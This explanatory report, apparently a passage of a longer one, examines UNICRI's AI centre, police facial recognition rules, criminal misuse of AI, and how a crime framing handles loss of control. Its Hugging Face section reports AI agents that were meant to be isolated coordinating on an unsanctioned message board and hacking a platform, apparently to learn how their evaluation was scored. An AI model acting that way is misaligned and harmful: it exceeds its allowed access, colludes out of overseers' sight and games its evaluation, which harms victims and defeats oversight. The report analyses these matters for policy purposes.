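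Publishing these figures would help critics as well as police. In the example of the crowd, the public would learn that the system had raised about 100 false alerts to find 9 people, and could decide whether that was worthwhile. Public trust is a poor measure of whether rights are safe. A force can win trust with good communication while treating a minority badly, and most people surveyed there might never have encountered the system.

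### Guidance compared with law

Binding law has already stopped some uses of facial recognition that guidance could only discourage. According to the World Economic Forum, a Brazilian court blocked facial recognition on São Paulo's public transport in 2021. In Britain, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because the rules did not adequately define who could be on a watch list or where police could use the cameras.

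The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most useful comparison because it covers much of the same ground as the framework.

| Use | The 2022 framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | An independent authority should approve it. In an emergency, senior officers may do so and tell the authority within 24 hours. | Police may not use it except for listed purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack, and only if national law allows it. In an emergency they must request approval within 24 hours. If refused, they must stop and delete the data. |
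| Investigative search | Experts should check each match, which remains only a lead. | This is a high-risk use. Police searching for a suspect must generally request approval within 48 hours, and cannot take a harmful decision based solely on a match. |
| Forecasting who will offend | Police should not use facial recognition for this. Other methods are outside its scope. | Forecasts based solely on profiling or personality traits are illegal. |
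| Forecasting where crime will happen | Outside its scope. | Generally legal. |

The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until as late as December 2027. The Act also has gaps, since police may still use a person-based forecast to support a human assessment based on objective facts about a crime, and systems used exclusively for national security are exempt. Ní Aoláin had warned the EU against a blanket exemption of this kind.

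The Act doesn't prevent false alerts either, and most alerts may still be wrong when police have permission to scan a crowd. The Act does change how often they may scan and what happens if they break the rules. Under the framework, the independent authority learns of an emergency scan within a day, but there is no stated consequence if it disapproves.

Voluntary guidance, such as a questionnaire, cannot restrain a force determined to ignore it. Human Rights Myanmar reports that the country's military is building a biometric system to map the whole population, starting with census data on up to 51 million people. No connection between UNICRI and the project has come to light, and it would be unfair to judge guidance meant for willing police forces by its effect on a military government.

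The same example also weakens the case for a UN ban. Any ban the Centre recommended would be voluntary too, and Myanmar's generals could ignore it as easily as they could ignore a checklist. Pressure on suppliers might achieve more. Ní Aoláin wanted states to stop transferring high-risk technology to governments with poor human-rights records, and some companies have restricted their own sales. Microsoft, for instance, pledged in 2020 not to sell facial recognition to US police until there was a federal law governing its use.

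The argument therefore gives the Centre good reason to support a moratorium on routine live scanning while still helping police make investigative searches safer. It doesn't show that the Centre should stop advising police on AI altogether, since a body can oppose one use of a technology and set standards for another.

It also supports Ní Aoláin's proposal to make the Centre's help conditional. The Centre could publish the human-rights tests that a police force must pass before receiving training in high-risk tools, and suspend the training if the force later fails them. The Centre would lose some influence over the forces most likely to abuse AI. It would also have to apply the tests to the interior ministries that fund its programmes.

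## The crime-and-security framing and the risks of advanced AI

The dispute over police AI is about misapplication, in which a legitimate body causes harm by using AI. The Centre also studies misuse by criminals and terrorists, and it promotes AI as a tool for catching them. Researchers who study advanced AI share some of these concerns, but they also worry about AI systems that cause harm without being told to, and about companies that take risks to stay ahead of each other.

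### AI as a tool in someone's hands

All three parts of the Centre's work involve someone using AI for a purpose. A detective uses it to find a child, a fraudster to fake a voice, and a police chief to scan a crowd without proper safeguards. The remedies are fairly easy to identify, and consist of training the detective, catching the fraudster and restraining the police chief.

Criminals can exploit the same AI systems that police use. *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), which the Centre prepared with the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, describes how a digital rights activist reportedly paid about $200 for access to Moscow's facial recognition system and received a detailed record of her own movements over the previous months. A stalker or a terrorist could presumably have bought the same service. An advantage of the Centre's remit is that it covers both police and criminal uses of AI, so the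 Centre is well placed to notice such problems.

### Research on misuse

The Centre's first major study of criminal misuse was *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNICRI (2020) released with the EU police agency Europol and the cybersecurity company Trend Micro. It distinguished attacks that use AI, such as blackmail with a deepfake, from attacks on AI, such as corrupting the data a system learns from. A Trend Micro researcher said criminals were already using AI to guess passwords and clone voices. Other uses, such as convincing large-scale scams, were mostly forecasts.

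The partners recommended using AI to fight crime and doing more research on defences. Trend Micro sells security products, so it had an interest in that advice. *Algorithms and Terrorism* warned the following year that companies selling protection against a threat may favour an alarming account of it.

For the terrorism study, which Saudi Arabia funded, the researchers relied mainly on published material and one online meeting of experts. They defined a threat as a combination of intention and capability, and found mixed evidence on both:

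- **Intention:** Terrorists have relied on guns and explosives for more than a century because these weapons are dependable, while AI projects often fail. But the Islamic State group took less than a year to go from showing interest in drones to using them in its operations.
- **Capability:** The group's hackers mostly ran programs that other people had written, often without understanding them. But they could hire criminals with better skills.

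In 2021, UNICRI and UNCCT found no clear evidence that any terrorist organisation was using AI directly. They still advised caution, citing the 9/11 Commission's warning about failures of imagination.

Of the 27 experts surveyed at the meeting, 44% thought terrorist use of AI was "very likely" and the rest thought it "somewhat likely". This is weak evidence, since the organisers had invited the experts to review a report on that threat. Their ratings of three fictional scenarios are more interesting, because they considered the least spectacular one the most likely. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave 3.8 to terrorists crossing borders on passports with digitally blended photographs, 3.1 to a complex cyberattack on a vaccine supply and 2.8 to an assassination by drones.

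In 2024 the Centre worked on a study of generative AI and child sexual abuse, whose main point was that the technology helps investigators but also gives offenders a new way to make abusive material. UNICRI's *Generative AI* presents the study as a joint product of the Centre, the Bracket Foundation and the consultancy Value for Good. The disclaimer in Bracket Foundation and Value for Good's *Generative AI* states that those two organisations prepared the study "in cooperation with" the Centre, so they probably deserve much of the credit.

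### What has happened since

Later reports support the warnings about deepfakes and child abuse. According to SecurityWeek, Europol's 2025 threat assessment found that AI had significantly increased the volume of child abuse material online and made it harder to identify offenders. It also described voice cloning and live video deepfakes as new means of fraud and extortion. UNICEF's *Artificial Intelligence and Child Sexual Abuse and Exploitation* (2026) calls the spread of tools that produce child abuse material "a significant escalation" in the risks to children.

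*Generative AI*, an article in UNICRI's magazine (Aoukar, Maddox and Apple, 2026), cites about 29.2 million incidents reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but this figure covers online exploitation of every kind. IPS (2026) reports that US cases of "technology-facilitated" abuse rose from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 67,000. These figures probably count only cases involving AI, since reports of online abuse run to millions. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

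Fraud has changed even more. In 2021 UNICRI and UNCCT described existing AI systems as "narrow", meaning that each performed a single task. In its 2026 fraud assessment, INTERPOL warns of agentic AI, which can plan and carry out an entire fraud campaign without a person directing each step. It also says AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. The gangs that adopt AI first may already be the best organised, so AI wouldn't necessarily multiply a given criminal's profits by 4.5.

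UNICRI itself has acknowledged that little is known about the scale of the problem. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, finds no systematic, comparable evidence on how widely criminals use AI or how much it helps them. Police and victims report individual incidents, and the records rarely have a place to note AI's involvement. Policy therefore depends heavily on striking cases. This is a fair criticism of the whole field, including the Centre's work. A crime institute could help by designing a few standard questions about AI for crime reports and asking the police forces it trains to use them.

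INTERPOL (2026) announced on 3 December that its General Assembly had adopted resolutions on AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism. The resolutions show that police chiefs are worried, but not how often terrorists use AI.

### Where the crime framing fits advanced AI

People who study advanced AI often worry about misuse at scale, where AI lets one person or a small group do damage that once required a large organisation. This overlaps with the Centre's work on cyberattacks and deepfakes. JD Supra's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a legal commentary on a major scientific assessment of AI risk, similarly says that general-purpose AI makes it easier for new offenders to start committing fraud.

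UNICRI's work on crime also overlaps with the risks of advanced AI in the area of weapons knowledge. UNICRI has long worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it offers training on prosecuting chemical and biological crimes. If an AI model helped someone make such a weapon, the case would raise questions that UNICRI's staff already study. But a successful attack might kill so many people that an arrest afterwards would do little good. Preventing one would depend partly on the company that made the model taking precautions long before the police had a suspect.

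Loss of control and competition between developers are harder to describe as crimes.

| Concern | Who causes the harm | Intent | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal or terrorist | A person intends harm or unlawful gain | Usually identifiable victims |
| Misapplication | A police force or other legitimate body | Someone chose to use the system but may not have intended harm | People whom police wrongly suspect, watch or arrest |
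| Loss of control | An AI system acting without human direction | No person intended the harm | Anyone from a single company to the whole of humanity |
| Competition between developers | Several companies together | Each may intend only to keep up | Perhaps nobody until a system fails |

In *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, an interview on The Trajectory podcast, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares competition between AI developers to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each release a new model now or spend six months testing it first. Both would prefer that they both test than that neither does. But a company can win customers by releasing while its rival tests, and it loses customers if it tests while its rival releases. Each therefore does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so neither spends the six months testing.

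Nobody in this example has broken a law or intended harm, so the police have nothing to investigate. Russell wants governments to set enforceable red lines. If a government made it a crime to cross one, the subject would come within criminal justice, and legislators might want a crime institute's advice on drafting the offence and gathering evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A July 2026 incident shows how far criminal law can go. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

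Hugging Face was the victim in this case, and the conduct would probably be a crime if a person had done it deliberately. A prosecutor could ask whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack and let it continue, whether managers ignored warnings, and whether anyone hid evidence. In some countries, the prosecutor could also ask whether the company itself was criminally liable. But laws against hacking generally require that a person meant to gain access without permission, so a hacking charge would probably fail if no one had that intent.

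California instead sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation resembles misapplication, since UNICRI's phrase "legitimate actors" could include a company as well as a police force. The Centre's categories are therefore flexible enough to describe OpenAI's part in the case, but they describe the agents' part much less well.

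Criminal law cannot settle the scientific and engineering questions of why agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together, whether new training would stop them or only teach them to hide such behaviour, and whether people could stop a more capable system that did the same thing. A court also cannot usefully punish an AI agent, because the agent has no legal personality and its developer can run another copy.

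Better police cooperation would help with only part of this. More than 80 states have signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which is meant to speed up cooperation between countries, but it had not entered into force by September 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Crime Congress* (2026). Once in force, it could help investigators find out who ran a system and what they knew, but it would not help them predict what the next system will do.

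### An early interest in superintelligence

UNICRI discussed loss of control over AI at the UN before it had a Centre. In October 2015, UNICRI and Georgia's UN mission organised a meeting on the security risks of new technologies, chaired by Irakli Beridze, who now heads the Centre. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke there about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gizmodo dates the meeting to 14 October, while UNICRI lists it under 7 October.

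Bostrom told the delegates that the "control problem", how to keep such a system doing what people want, was unsolved. He said that solutions that seem obvious tend to fail on examination, and that people need a working solution before they build the system. He called superintelligence an existential risk, one that could end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects, and recommended a new field of research on control.

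The emphasis had changed by the time Global Initiative (2018) interviewed Beridze about AI and policing. He said UNICRI had focused on criminal justice, crime prevention and security since the Centre opened. He wanted the UN to identify AI's risks, "whether minimal or substantial", but did not mention superintelligence. None of the nine chapters in *Algorithms and Terrorism* is about superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, though its chapter of definitions has a paragraph on each.

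Beridze remained interested in the subject. In an interview from the pandemic years, Forbes Georgia's *What Does the Digital Revolution Have in Store for Us?*, he said the complete replacement of human intelligence was still "very far" away but feasible. In October 2025 he discussed AGI in The Trajectory's *Can the UN Help with Global AGI Governance?* According to the host's summary, Beridze argued that chemical weapons were easier to control than a general-purpose technology that everyone wants, because they were narrow, outdated and ultimately unwanted. He has relevant experience, having worked on disarmament and non-proliferation for the UN since 2000.

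His personal interest has had little visible effect on the Centre's programme. The Centre's 2025 article for UKTN lists bias, surveillance abuse, cyber-enabled crime, child abuse material and terrorism among AI's most serious risks, but not loss of control. The AI work that UNICRI lists for 2025 and 2026 includes a workshop for high-school students and a project on monitoring crowds while protecting privacy. No title in the list mentions AGI or superintelligence. Earmarked funding is one likely reason, since a course on child abuse investigations is of more immediate use to interior ministries than research on the control problem.

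### Other UN bodies

The UN now has broader forums for these questions. In September 2024, a high-level advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and member states included both in the Global Digital Compact, as AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* recounts. The panel's job is to assess the evidence, while the Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The Messenger's *Kavelashvili Addresses UN's First AI Governance Forum, Meets Guterres in Geneva* (2026) does not mention the Centre in covering the opening, but the article is mostly about Georgia's president, so the omission is weak evidence that the Centre had no role.

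Neither forum can compel a company to do anything. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) identifies three obstacles: a lack of money, rivalry between the United States and China, and weak enforcement. The Centre also faces a lack of money and weak enforcement.

A separate UN body, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), covers military AI. UNIDIR (2026) describes its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security as a "global, permanent platform" for AI governance in that field.

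Scholars who map AI governance often examine how the whole system fits together. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023), for example, begins with the UN advisory body and the G7. On such a map, the Centre would belong among the specialised bodies that advise on one area of policy, though this is an inference from its mandate and not a finding by these scholars.

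### Neglect or division of labour

The criticism that the Centre neglects advanced AI is a reasonable inference from these sources' views about the risks, though none of them makes it directly. If Bostrom is right about the stakes, a UN office for AI is spending its time on the smaller dangers. It also gave up a head start, since UNICRI had brought the control problem to the UN in 2015. The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025) reports that ten years later, an expert panel including Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was still urging the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and create an early-warning observatory. The panel evidently thought the UN's existing arrangements were inadequate.

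The case for a narrow remit rests on competence as well as money. The Centre knows police forces and courts, but has no obvious advantage in working out how to control a superintelligent system. Fraud and child abuse are also hurting people now. Brookings' *Should the UN govern global AI?* argues that UN and other efforts should run in parallel rather than under one body, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* doubts that a single agency could handle such different problems. Neither essay is about the Centre, but both support the idea that institutions should specialise.

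Specialisation is the better argument when the subject is research on controlling AI. It is weaker for cases like Hugging Face, which institutions can overlook because there may be no offender for a crime institute to study and no weapon for a disarmament institute. The Centre could cover part of this gap within its current mandate by teaching investigators to preserve an AI system's logs, to consider early on that nobody may have ordered the attack, and to pass what they learn to people who can examine the system.
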